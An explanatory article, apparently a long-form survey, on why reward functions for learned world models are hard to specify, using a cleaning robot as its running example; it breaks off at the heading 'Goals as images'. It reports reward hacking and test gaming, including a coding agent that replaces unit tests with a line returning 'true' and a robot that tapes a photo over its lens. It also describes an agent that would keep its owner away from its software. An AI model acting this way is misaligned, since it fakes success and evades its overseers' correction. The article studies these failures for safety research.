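# Reward functions for learned world models: why they are hard to specify and how their errors reach the plan

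## Rewards, world models and planning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, acts in an environment step by step and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a world model, an internal simulator of its environment, and uses it to predict where its actions would lead before it takes them. The agent also needs a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how good it is. Engineers can check the predictions against what happens next, but they cannot check the reward function this way because it stands in for what a person wants, which the sensors do not record.

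World models were until recently a specialist topic within reinforcement learning. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) now calls them a "central pillar" of the pursuit of general AI and points to large pretrained models from Meta (V-JEPA 2), Google DeepMind (Genie) and Nvidia (Cosmos). Yann LeCun left Meta after twelve years as its chief AI scientist to build world models at a new firm, AMI. Its seed round was reportedly $1bn (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

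### The cleaning robot and its return

Suppose the owner of a house with tiled floors wants a robot to keep it clean. The designer turns that wish into a reward function: at each time step, the robot earns one point for every floor tile on which its camera sees no dirt. The robot learns a model of the house by driving around, and it plans by trying out actions in the model first. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar fictional robot, in an office, to illustrate how machine-learning systems cause accidents. In one example, a robot rewarded for a mess-free environment might disable its vision.

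Murphy (2025) sets out the standard terms in *Reinforcement Learning*, and they apply easily to the robot. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, how much charge it has, which doors are open and where the dirt is. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as driving forward or lowering the brush. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state, and the *reward* is the number the robot receives after each step. The robot sees only a camera image, not the full state, so it has to estimate whatever is hidden, such as what lies behind the sofa, from earlier images. The reward is also calculated from the image, so dirt behind the sofa doesn't lower it.

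The *return* is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the robot stands in the kitchen and looks three steps ahead with γ = 0.9. If it starts sweeping at once, it will see 8 clean tiles at each step, for a return of 8 + 0.9 × 8 + 0.81 × 8 = 21.68. If it fetches the mop first, it will see 6, then 6, then 13, for a slightly higher return of 6 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 13 = 21.93. With γ = 0.5, the mop plan returns only 12.25 against 14 for sweeping, so the robot should sweep. The designer specifies the discount factor as well as the points, and changing it here changes the best plan even though the house and the owner's wishes stay the same.

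The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that count. It is 2 steps for γ = 0.5, 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Rewards lose weight gradually with distance, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away still counts for about 35% of its full value. Murphy interprets discounting as an assumption that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step, and gives the example of an agent that acts every tenth of a second with γ = 0.95, which has an effective horizon of two seconds. A cleaning robot with those settings would rarely fetch a mop, because the benefit would come too late to count for much.

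The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. Reward and value can differ greatly. A robot that keeps 8 tiles clean forever receives a reward of 8 per step, and at γ = 0.9 the value of its state is 80. Inside the mop cupboard, the reward may be zero because the camera shows no clean floor, yet the value can be high because the robot comes out with a mop. By the Bellman equation, the value of a state equals the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Many algorithms use this recursion to estimate values because they cannot add up an infinite sum.

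### What a world model contains

In model-based reinforcement learning, the term "world model" often has a narrow meaning. Zidan and colleagues define it as a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. The transition function, or *dynamics model*, takes the current state and an action and returns a probability for each possible next state. The reward predictor, or *reward model*, predicts the expected reward from the same input. To fit the dynamics model, the robot stores its experience as triples of state, action and next state, and training adjusts a neural network until it assigns high probability to the next states that actually followed. Many systems fit the reward model at the same time, using one combined training loss.

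Camera images are large, and most of what they contain is irrelevant to cleaning. Many world models therefore first compress the images so far into a *latent state*, a much shorter vector of learned features, and predict the next latent state instead of the next image. A *rollout* is a chain of such predictions. The dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, then repeats this from the predicted state with the next action, for as many steps as the planner requires.

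Outside reinforcement learning, "world model" has a broader meaning. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), defines it as a compressed model of how the physical world passes from state to state, built with finite computing power. The definition does not include reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe the newest kind as models that learn from images and video, often at internet scale, to predict how an environment will evolve. Ordinary video contains no record of reward, so a model trained on it may predict very well how a spill will spread across a kitchen, but it gives a planner no reason to avoid the spill until someone adds a reward.

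Learned models are attractive mainly because they reduce the amount of real experience needed. Murphy notes that leading model-free methods, which learn by trial and error alone, need millions of frames of an Atari game, equivalent to many days of play, while people need only minutes. OpenAI's robot hand needed the equivalent of a hundred years of simulated practice to learn to handle a Rubik's cube. A cleaning robot that learned by real trial and error would also break many vases in the process.

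### Two ways of planning

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts planning methods by when the agent uses its model. In *decision-time planning*, the agent uses the model to choose its next move while acting. In *background planning*, the agent uses the model away from the real environment to improve a policy, which it can later follow without looking ahead.

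A common search procedure for decision-time planning is the cross-entropy method. For the robot, the planner might start by drawing a few hundred random sequences of, say, fifteen motor commands. The dynamics model rolls each sequence forward from the current state, and the reward model scores every step. The planner adds a value estimate for the last state to account for rewards after step fifteen. It keeps the best tenth of the sequences, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats this several times. The robot then carries out only the first command of the best sequence, takes a new image and starts over. In problems with a short list of possible moves, such as board games, planners usually use a tree search instead. DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman play by searching such a tree entirely inside a learned latent model.

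Searching over fixed sequences has its own weakness, which Murphy illustrates with a small example. An agent makes two moves, each up or down. If it goes down first, it gets a reward of 20 whatever it does second. If it goes up first, it lands in one of two places with equal probability. In one, moving up gives a reward of 30 and moving down gives nothing; in the other, the rewards are reversed. Every fixed sequence that begins with up averages 15, so the search chooses to go down first and gets 20. An agent that planned to choose its second move after seeing where the first had led would go up and get 30 every time. Searching over fixed sequences therefore loses a third of the achievable reward in this example, even though the dynamics and rewards are exactly right.

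Background planning happens before the robot needs to act. The robot sits on its charger overnight and starts thousands of imagined rollouts from situations it stored during the day. Its current policy chooses the actions, the world model predicts the consequences and rewards, and a standard learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the actions that led to high predicted returns. In the morning, the robot uses the policy to choose actions directly from its camera images, without searching. Dreamer agents learn this way, using rollouts of latent states. MBPO keeps its rollouts short because the model's errors grow with rollout length.

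Decision-time planning is much slower than background planning when the agent has to act, but Murphy points out that engineers can train the world model on data without rewards and then use it to optimise any reward function. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* adds that decision-time planning adapts at once to a changed goal, but brings the model's errors into every new decision. Correcting a mistake in a decision-time planner's reward can change the robot's next move, though the value estimate at the end of each sequence will still reflect the old reward until the designer fits it again. With background planning, the whole policy reflects the old reward until the designer trains it further. Many systems combine the two methods. MuZero, for example, learns a policy that proposes moves and then refines the proposals by search.

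### From the intended objective to the value estimate

What the robot is "trying to do" can mean four different things, and discussions of planning agents often conflate them.

| Term | Meaning | For the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | What the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down | A clean house, with nothing broken and nobody in the way |
| Specified reward | The function or signal the designer supplies to stand for it | One point per step for each tile on which the camera sees no dirt |
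| Reward model | A learned function that predicts the specified reward, or human judgements, for a state and action | A network that predicts the points from a latent state |
| Value estimate | The predicted sum of discounted future rewards | The score of "fetch the mop first" |

Each row stands in for the one above it, and something can go wrong at every step down.

Designers leave things out when they turn an intended objective into a specified reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to codify exactly, so the agent always optimises a proxy. An omission does harm when it reverses the order of two plans. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a numerical example of a robot in a three-room house. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives one point for the attic and nothing for the bedroom or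 the kitchen. Cleaning only the attic therefore scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner would value these plans at 1 and 2. The rule about visible dirt has a similar gap. If the software treats a tile outside the camera's view as having no visible dirt, the robot does best by facing the wall.

Even when the specified reward is right, the reward model can be wrong, because it has to be learned. The designer's rule scores camera images, but a rollout may contain only latent states, so the network has to predict how many points an image would have earned. It was trained on the rooms and lighting the robot has met so far, and it may misjudge flour on a white tile even though the rule would have scored a good image of it correctly. Amodei and colleagues treat a related case as a separate class of accident, in which the designer can evaluate the true objective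 only rarely, for instance by asking a person, and the system extrapolates badly from the few answers it has.

Reward and value are also easy to confuse, especially when the reward model learns from people's choices. Somebody who likes to see the robot holding a mop probably likes it because of the clean kitchen that should follow. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage this confusion can do in a world with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which has zero reward and is slow to leave. It can move from there to an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per step, and then to a goal state with a large reward M, before returning to the common state. Suppose M is 100 and a full round takes 100 steps on average, 98 of them in the common state. An agent that keeps going round earns (100 − 1)/100 = 0.99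 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct except in the intermediate state, where it is 5 instead of −1 because people like to see the agent there. Under the learned reward, going round earns 1.05 per step and staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst that any policy can achieve. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for this toy world, but they expect similar trouble wherever a rewarding state is hard to revisit and a merely useful one is easy to stay in. The robot fits this description, since it can keep holding the mop more easily than it can get the kitchen clean again.

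The last step, from the reward model to the value estimate, also depends on the dynamics model. A value estimate adds up predicted rewards over predicted states. Each prediction in a rollout starts from the previous one, so small errors accumulate and the predicted states diverge from the real ones. If the dynamics model was never trained on mopping a greasy floor, it may predict clean tiles where the real mop would leave a smear. The resulting plan will be bad even if the reward model scores the predicted tiles correctly.

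A robot that leaves the kitchen dirty may have a bad rule, a bad reward model, a bad dynamics model or just a poor search, and watching the robot does not show which. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends keeping the descriptive part of an agent, which predicts, separate from the normative part, which chooses, because merging them makes it impossible to tell where a failure began. The repairs also differ. More driving around the kitchen will improve the dynamics model but will not fix a rule that rewards the robot for looking at the wall. Errors in the chosen plan also tend to be larger than average, because a search for the highest score tends to select plans that the model or the reward overrates. When the dynamics model overrates them, this is usually called *model exploitation*. When a policy scores well on the specified or learned reward but does worse on the intended objective,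 it is called *reward hacking*.

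## Why the intended objective is hard to write as a reward

For some tasks, such as chess, the designer can write the intended objective down exactly. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives a complete reward function for chess, which is 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for everything else. Protecting the queen needs no reward of its own because it matters only as a way of winning. A cleaning robot's owner has no final position in mind. She cares about the floors, the vases, the cat, the noise and the electricity bill for as long as she owns the robot, and the designer has to turn these concerns into one number per step without having seen her house.

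### What the designer leaves out

Suppose the designer tested the robot in an empty show flat, but the owner's daughter leaves a half-finished jigsaw puzzle on the floor. The software takes the pieces for dirt, so the robot earns the most reward by sweeping them up. Leaving puzzles out of the reward has the same effect as deciding that they are worthless. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward counts progress towards the destination but ignores the passengers' comfort. The car may learn to accelerate and brake harshly.

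The designer can add a penalty for sweeping up puzzles only after somebody has thought of that case. A reward that is right in one house may also be wrong in another. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that for some tasks a correct reward exists in each of several environments, but no single reward is correct in all of them, even when the environments share the same states and actions. For such a task, the designer would have to know which house the robot was going to before writing the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* defines the proxy reward so that the designer lacks this knowledge. Given the true reward, the proxy is statistically independent of the environment, so the designer cannot have tailored it to the environment where the agent ends up.

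### Weighing one aim against another

Even a complete list of aims would need a weight for each one. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier remark that it is hard to set a meaningful penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. For driving, Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of outcome that matter, including collisions, fuel and effects on people outside the car, and point out that manufacturers, passengers and pedestrians would weigh them differently.

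A bad weight can look sensible. Suppose a cleaning robot gets 100 points for a full run, 0 for staying on the charger, and 50 minus a penalty for a run that ends halfway with a broken vase. A penalty of 100 seems severe because it cancels the points from a full run. But the failed run then scores −50, so going out has a higher expected score than staying on the charger if more than one run in three succeeds. The robot would go out even if it broke a vase on six runs out of ten. If the owner accepts a breakage on at most one run in a hundred, the penalty has to be at least 9,950.

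Knox and colleagues applied this kind of test to published rewards for self-driving cars. They collected 19 papers, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten in detail, usually by writing to the researchers. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the scores of a drive that reaches its destination, a drive that crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher score than staying parked. They then worked out how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would score higher. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, it could crash about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

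One argument for lenient penalties is that a car that has barely learned to steer will crash often. If the penalty is too large, the car may correctly learn that staying still earns the most reward, and then it gathers no experience and never improves. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The final reward should describe the task, which does not depend on the driver's skill.

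### Measurements that stand in for the aim

Robots can game other measurements besides visible dirt. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) cites a textbook example in which a vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust dumps it out to collect it again. The paper also mentions an agent in a boat-racing game that looped in place to collect points instead of winning the race. Google DeepMind (2020) called such behaviour specification gaming and blamed the description of the task, arguing that a learning algorithm that finds a high-scoring loophole is working properly.

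Knox and colleagues distinguish between outcomes that people care about and measurements that are only correlated with those outcomes. The owner cares about electricity, so using a little more of it to get a much cleaner floor may be a good trade, and the robot can safely make such trades if the weights are right. She doesn't care about the camera image for its own sake, so a robot that improves the image may do so at the expense of what she wants.

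Coding agents have brought the same problem into everyday software. Programmers use unit tests, small programs that check whether code gives the right output. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* describes a case from DeepMind's MONA paper in which an agent is rewarded for passing the tests. The agent can also score highly by replacing the tests with a line that always returns "true".

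The essay replies to reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who suggest tailoring rewards to each user by having a neural network pick and combine measurements. For "improve my fitness", the network might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The essay objects that an agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. Silver and Sutton would also let users report how satisfied they are, and use the answers to correct the reward. This feedback would catch a cleaning robot that stares at the wall, because the owner comes home to a dirty floor. It would be much slower to catch a robot that pushes dirt under the sofa, where neither the owner nor the camera can see it.

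### Sparse rewards and shaping

The designer could try to avoid these problems by rewarding only the final result, for instance by giving one point when the owner inspects the house and finds it clean. This *sparse* reward is closer to what she wants, but the robot learns very little from it. A new robot that drives about at random will almost never clean a whole house, so nearly all its runs score zero, and promising attempts score the same as useless ones. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, which is called *reward shaping*. The resulting *dense* reward gives the robot something to learn from at almost every step, but the robot may learn the wrong behavior.

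In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) explained this kind of failure and showed how to avoid it. Klassen's lecture slides on that paper (2016) give a numerical version of the bicycle example. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 points overall and a move back still loses 1. Riding forward and back therefore earns 1 point each time, so an agent can collect more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

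The solution is to take the bonus away again when the agent goes back. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might rise by 3 with each step closer to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is then the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With no discounting (γ = 1), a move forward earns a bonus of 3 and a move back loses 3. Riding forward and back now loses 2 points, the same as without shaping.

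This works for any potential because the intermediate terms cancel when the shaping rewards along a path are added up. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The next contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, which removes the γΦ(s₁). After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. With γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term goes to zero as T grows, and the second depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore lowers the value of a state by Φ(s) under every policy, so the order of the policies stays the same and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change, apart from rescaling the whole reward, may make a worse policy optimal, and the designer can't rule this out without knowing more about the environment.

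The ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state. This would make every shaped value zero and learning easy, but a designer who knew the optimal values would have little need to train an agent. Rough guesses can still help. For a grid in which moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that an agent makes the same updates throughout learning if, instead of receiving shaped rewards, it uses the potential as its initial estimate of value, which experience can then correct.

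With a short planning horizon, shaping can change which plan the robot chooses. If the robot looks only fifteen steps ahead, the term γ¹⁵Φ(s₁₅) still carries about a fifth of its weight at γ = 0.9. The term cancels if the designer fitted the value estimate at the end of the plan to the shaped reward, but not if the designer fitted it to the original reward. The guarantee also does not improve the original reward. If that reward mistakenly rewards the robot for facing the wall, a good potential will only help it learn to do so sooner.

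Designers often shape rewards without using potentials. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed clearly used shaping, such as rewards or penalties for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues examined eight of these papers closely, and none said which part of the reward was shaping or discussed whether the shaping left the best policy unchanged.

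### What experts do when they write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people, mostly graduate students, write rewards for a small computer game. All had training or research experience in reinforcement learning. Food lies in one corner of a grid and water in another, and the agent should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The correct reward was simply 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it.

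Yet 97% of the participants shaped their rewards, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed to solve the task in at least one layout. In the easy layouts, which had food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, but only 47% were valid when food and water were in opposite corners.

The participants' comments show where many of the errors came from. Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions by how good each one seemed and assigned rewards in that order. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reasonable-looking reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. A hungry agent at the water earns 0.3 on every step, while a trip to the food risks thirst and a run of penalties on the way back. Only 30% of the participants mentioned rewards adding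 up over time, although the algorithm maximises their discounted sum.

Booth and colleagues also found that people fit their rewards to the algorithm they are using. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice when the researchers trained new agents on both with a standard algorithm. One participant dropped a reward that scored about 138,000 with one such algorithm and chose another that scored about 1,000. In a separate computer experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents did with them at a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and again at γ = 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Designers who tune a reward by trial and error at one discount factor therefore can't expect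 it to work well at another.

The experiment used one small game and a one-hour session, and working engineers may take more care. But trial and error is common outside the experiment too. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, and 92% had used it to design their latest reward. All eight groups of driving researchers who described their process to Knox and colleagues had also used it.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

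Some tasks cannot be expressed by the kind of reward that reinforcement learning normally uses. This is a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. Abel and colleagues describe a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of paths through the environment. For each description, they find tasks that no Markov reward can express. One is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

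The cleaning robot shows why with only two states, the kitchen and the hall. It alternates between them on a fixed schedule, whatever it does, and cleans each room with either pine or lemon soap. The owner doesn't mind which soap it uses, as long as both rooms smell the same. The two good policies are therefore pine in both rooms and lemon in both. The two bad policies use pine in one room and lemon in the other.

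The robot's choices don't affect where it goes, so each room has the same total discounted weight under every policy. At γ = 0.9, starting in the kitchen, the kitchen has a weight of 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26 and the hall 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74. The value of a policy is 5.26 times its kitchen reward plus 4.74 times its hall reward. If the designer gives one point for pine in either room and nothing for lemon, the four policies have these values:

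| Policy | Owner's view | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pine in both rooms | Good | 10.00 |
| Pine in the kitchen, lemon in the hall | Bad | 5.26 |
| Lemon in the kitchen, pine in the hall | Bad | 4.74 |
| Lemon in both rooms | Good | 0 |

One of the good policies has the lowest value. Changing the rewards can't put both good policies above both bad ones. The two good policies together use each soap once in each room, and so do the two bad ones, so each pair's values always add up to the same total (here, 10 + 0 and 5.26 + 4.74). If both good policies had higher values than both bad ones, the good pair's total would have to be larger. Abel and colleagues use the opposite case, where the agent should take a different action in each state.

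The designer can get around the problem by adding information to the state. If the state also records which soap the robot used last, a reward of one point for using the same soap again is enough. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes clear that the impossibility holds for rewards that use the same states as the environment. But the designer has to know what to record, and a reward that depends on the whole history is hard to learn because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length.

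Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a correct reward for a small, fully known environment or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states and actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no correct reward. Sets whose policies differed more were harder to express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that these results rest on counterexamples and do not identify exactly which tasks are impossible to express. Random sets of policies are also a poor guide to what owners of cleaning robots ask for. In a real house, forgetting to mention the vase is probably a more common problem than wanting something no reward can express.

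### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers will keep making mistakes, a robot might do better not to take their rewards literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose *inverse reward design*, in which the robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly over dirt paths while avoiding grass, and she tests it on a map with dirt and grass. In the real world, the robot meets lava, which her reward doesn't cover. If it takes the reward literally, it may drive straight in. A more careful robot would notice that Alice had no reason to include lava in the reward, because her test map contained none.

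The method uses rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as the number of dirt, grass and lava tiles on a route. It starts from a set of possible true rewards, each with a vector of weights w and a prior probability P(w). After reading Alice's written weights w̃, which she chose for the training environment M̃, the robot updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

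φ̃ is the average feature totals that a robot would collect in the training environment if it followed the written reward. The product w·φ̃ is the score this behaviour would get if w were the true reward. The number β measures how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over all the rewards she could have written, so the fraction is the probability that she would write this one if she wanted w.

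Suppose the test map has two routes, one over ten tiles of dirt and the other over ten tiles of grass, and Alice can write a reward that leads to either route. If she values dirt at 0.1 per tile and grass at −0.2, the dirt route is worth 1 to her and the grass route −2. With β = 1, she writes the dirt reward with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁻²), or about 95%. If the two values are swapped, that probability is about 5%. A robot that initially considers both cases equally likely will, after seeing the dirt reward, assign a probability of about 95% to her preferring dirt. Suppose also that lava might be worth 0 or −100 per tile to her. The test map has no lava, so she would have written the same reward in both cases. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the reward, and will drive around lava if it plans cautiously.

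Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst plausible reward ran into lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements per tile. It did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that was trained only on the familiar kinds of ground and could mistake lava for the target.

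Booth and colleagues say their study supports inverse reward design, because many experts wrote rewards that worked in easy layouts but failed in hard ones. The method's weak point is its assumed model of the designer. In the example above, setting β to 1 gave a 95% probability that Alice preferred dirt. Setting it to 0.1 would give only 57%, and nothing in her written reward shows which value of β is right. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the method requires knowing which rewards she could have written and what behaviour each would produce.

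Above all, the method assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the training environment. If the cleaning robot could already earn full points in the show flat by facing the wall, inverse reward design would treat facing the wall as evidence of what the designer wanted. The expert's reward that kept the agent at the water would mislead the method in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats a designer's errors as independent and does not account for systematic ones, and they leave experiments with human designers to future work.

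In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment and the method combines them, so she doesn't have to find one reward that works in every environment. But the method assumes that the rewards are independent of each other given what she really wants. If she writes rewards for ten houses and forgets to penalize broken vases in all of them, the method will count one mistake as ten separate pieces of evidence that she doesn't mind broken vases.

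## What a reward refers to inside a learned world model

A designer who knew exactly what the owner wanted, and how to weigh it, would still have to define the reward in terms of something the robot can compute. This is easy in a hand-built simulator, where the programmer has created a variable for the dirt on each tile and the reward can count the tiles where that variable is zero. A learned world model has no such variable, only a latent state of perhaps several hundred unnamed numbers. The designer can calculate the reward from the images or from the latent state, or can try to make it refer to the dirt itself, wherever the model represents it.

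### Rewarding what the camera shows

The rule about visible dirt uses the images, so a robot can exploit it by facing the wall. The designer could close this gap by giving reward only when enough floor is in view, but the problem is more general, as Ring and Orseau argue in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagine a *delusion box*, any mechanism that lets an agent change its own inputs before they reach it. The agent chooses what the box does as part of its action, and at first the box leaves the inputs unchanged. For the cleaning robot, the box could be a photograph of a spotless kitchen that the robot can tape over its lens.

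Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability, by the agent's own estimate, that a delusion box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using one. If the box exists, using it gives a reward of 1, so using it is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, where the last term generously assumes that a world without a box would offer full reward. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

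P > 1/(2 − r̄)

A robot that usually sees 60% of the tiles clean would tape over its lens once it was about 71% sure that this would work. At 90% clean tiles, it would have to be about 91% sure. Better cleaning only delays the taping, because exploring the house can make the robot almost certain that the tape would work. The dynamics model correctly predicts that a taped lens will show clean tiles, and with a more accurate model the robot would find the trick sooner.

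Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion for an agent that pursues a goal defined on its observations and for one that tries to predict its observations correctly, since the predicting agent can feed itself a predictable sequence. An agent that seeks knowledge is the exception, because it learns nothing about the rest of the world from inputs it has programmed itself. However, it has no particular reason to do a useful task such as cleaning a kitchen. Ring and Orseau also consider a special case in which the environment can overwrite the agent's program. An agent that can already give itself full reward then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive, so the robot with the taped lens would want to keep its owner away from its software.

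All of this concerns idealised agents with unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau present most of it as "arguments" rather than proofs. A real robot would tape over its lens only if its search included that action and its model predicted the result.

### Rewarding the inferred state

People can enjoy a film without believing it, and their plans depend on what they think is going on outside the cinema. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, builds a reply to the delusion box on this observation. The agent first infers a model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It then calculates utility, which plays the role of reward here, from the hidden states that the model considers possible:

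u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Each z is a possible history of hidden states. Its utility counts in proportion to its probability.

Suppose 4 of the 10 tiles in the kitchen are clean. Taping the photograph over the lens makes the image show 10 clean tiles, but a robot that knows about the photograph still estimates that 4 are clean. If the robot sweeps instead, the image shows 8 clean tiles and the robot's estimate is also 8. A reward based on images is therefore higher for taping (10 against 8), while a reward based on the inferred state is higher for sweeping (8 against 4).

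Hibbard gives two examples. In the first, the environment contains a bit that is reset at random every four steps. The agent sees the bit and scores a point whenever it predicts the next value correctly. It can be certain on three steps out of four and will be right half the time on the fourth, for an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. A delusion box would let the agent replace what it sees of the bit with any value it chose. If it kept the box on, it would lose track of the true value and its average would drop to 0.5, so it leaves the box off. In the second example, the agent never sees the bit it is scored on and has to infer it from two others. Random disturbances would soon make an old estimate unreliable, so this agent also keeps watching the two bits it can see.

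Both agents avoid the box because they need information to score. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation. He gives examples but no general proof. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) adds that the approach needs an accurate model, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself trying to dry his hair. A cleaning robot infers its latent state from the same camera. If it has never seen a photograph of a floor, it may infer a clean floor from the one taped over its lens, and the reward on that inferred state will also be 10.

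The designer also has to supply the utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function is about. Hibbard proposes writing specifications, such as descriptions, images or sounds, and having software match them to structures in the model once it exists. In his example with the unseen bit, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable in the learned model fits. He assumes that matching software is available for harder cases. He also accepts that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning, and that the match may change as the model does. When the model is a network with hundreds of unnamed features, most of the work of specifying the reward is finding which features represent the dirt.

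### Features that change their meaning

One practical way to find the dirt is to label some images and fit a small reward model that predicts the labels from the latent state. If the designer then freezes this reward model so that nothing can corrupt it, but lets the world model keep learning, the frozen reward may come to refer to something other than dirt.

Suppose the first feature of the latent state tracks dirt, the second tracks brightness, and the reward is minus the first. Further training could swap the two features. If the dynamics model changes to match, its predictions will be as good as before, so the training loss won't reveal the swap. But the frozen reward now penalises brightness, and the robot does best by switching off the lights. More generally, if training replaces every latent state z with Rz, where R is any rotation or reflection, a dynamics model that changes along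 with it predicts equally well. But a frozen reward w·z becomes w·Rz, which weights the original features differently. Real drift is probably more gradual than a swap, which also makes it harder to notice.

LeCun's design for an autonomous agent has this difficulty, because it includes an immutable module that computes the agent's basic costs, the opposite of rewards. A reader of a critique of the design by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes commented that the module probably takes latent variables as its input. Byrnes replied that he did not see how this could work, since those variables keep changing as the agent learns while the module is supposed to stay fixed. Freezing the features as well would solve this, but the robot could then never learn to represent something new, such as the difference between a stain and a pattern in a rug. The designer could instead refit the reward model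 after every change to the features, but the reward would then keep its meaning only in situations that the labelled images cover, and the module would no longer be immutable.

### Goals as images

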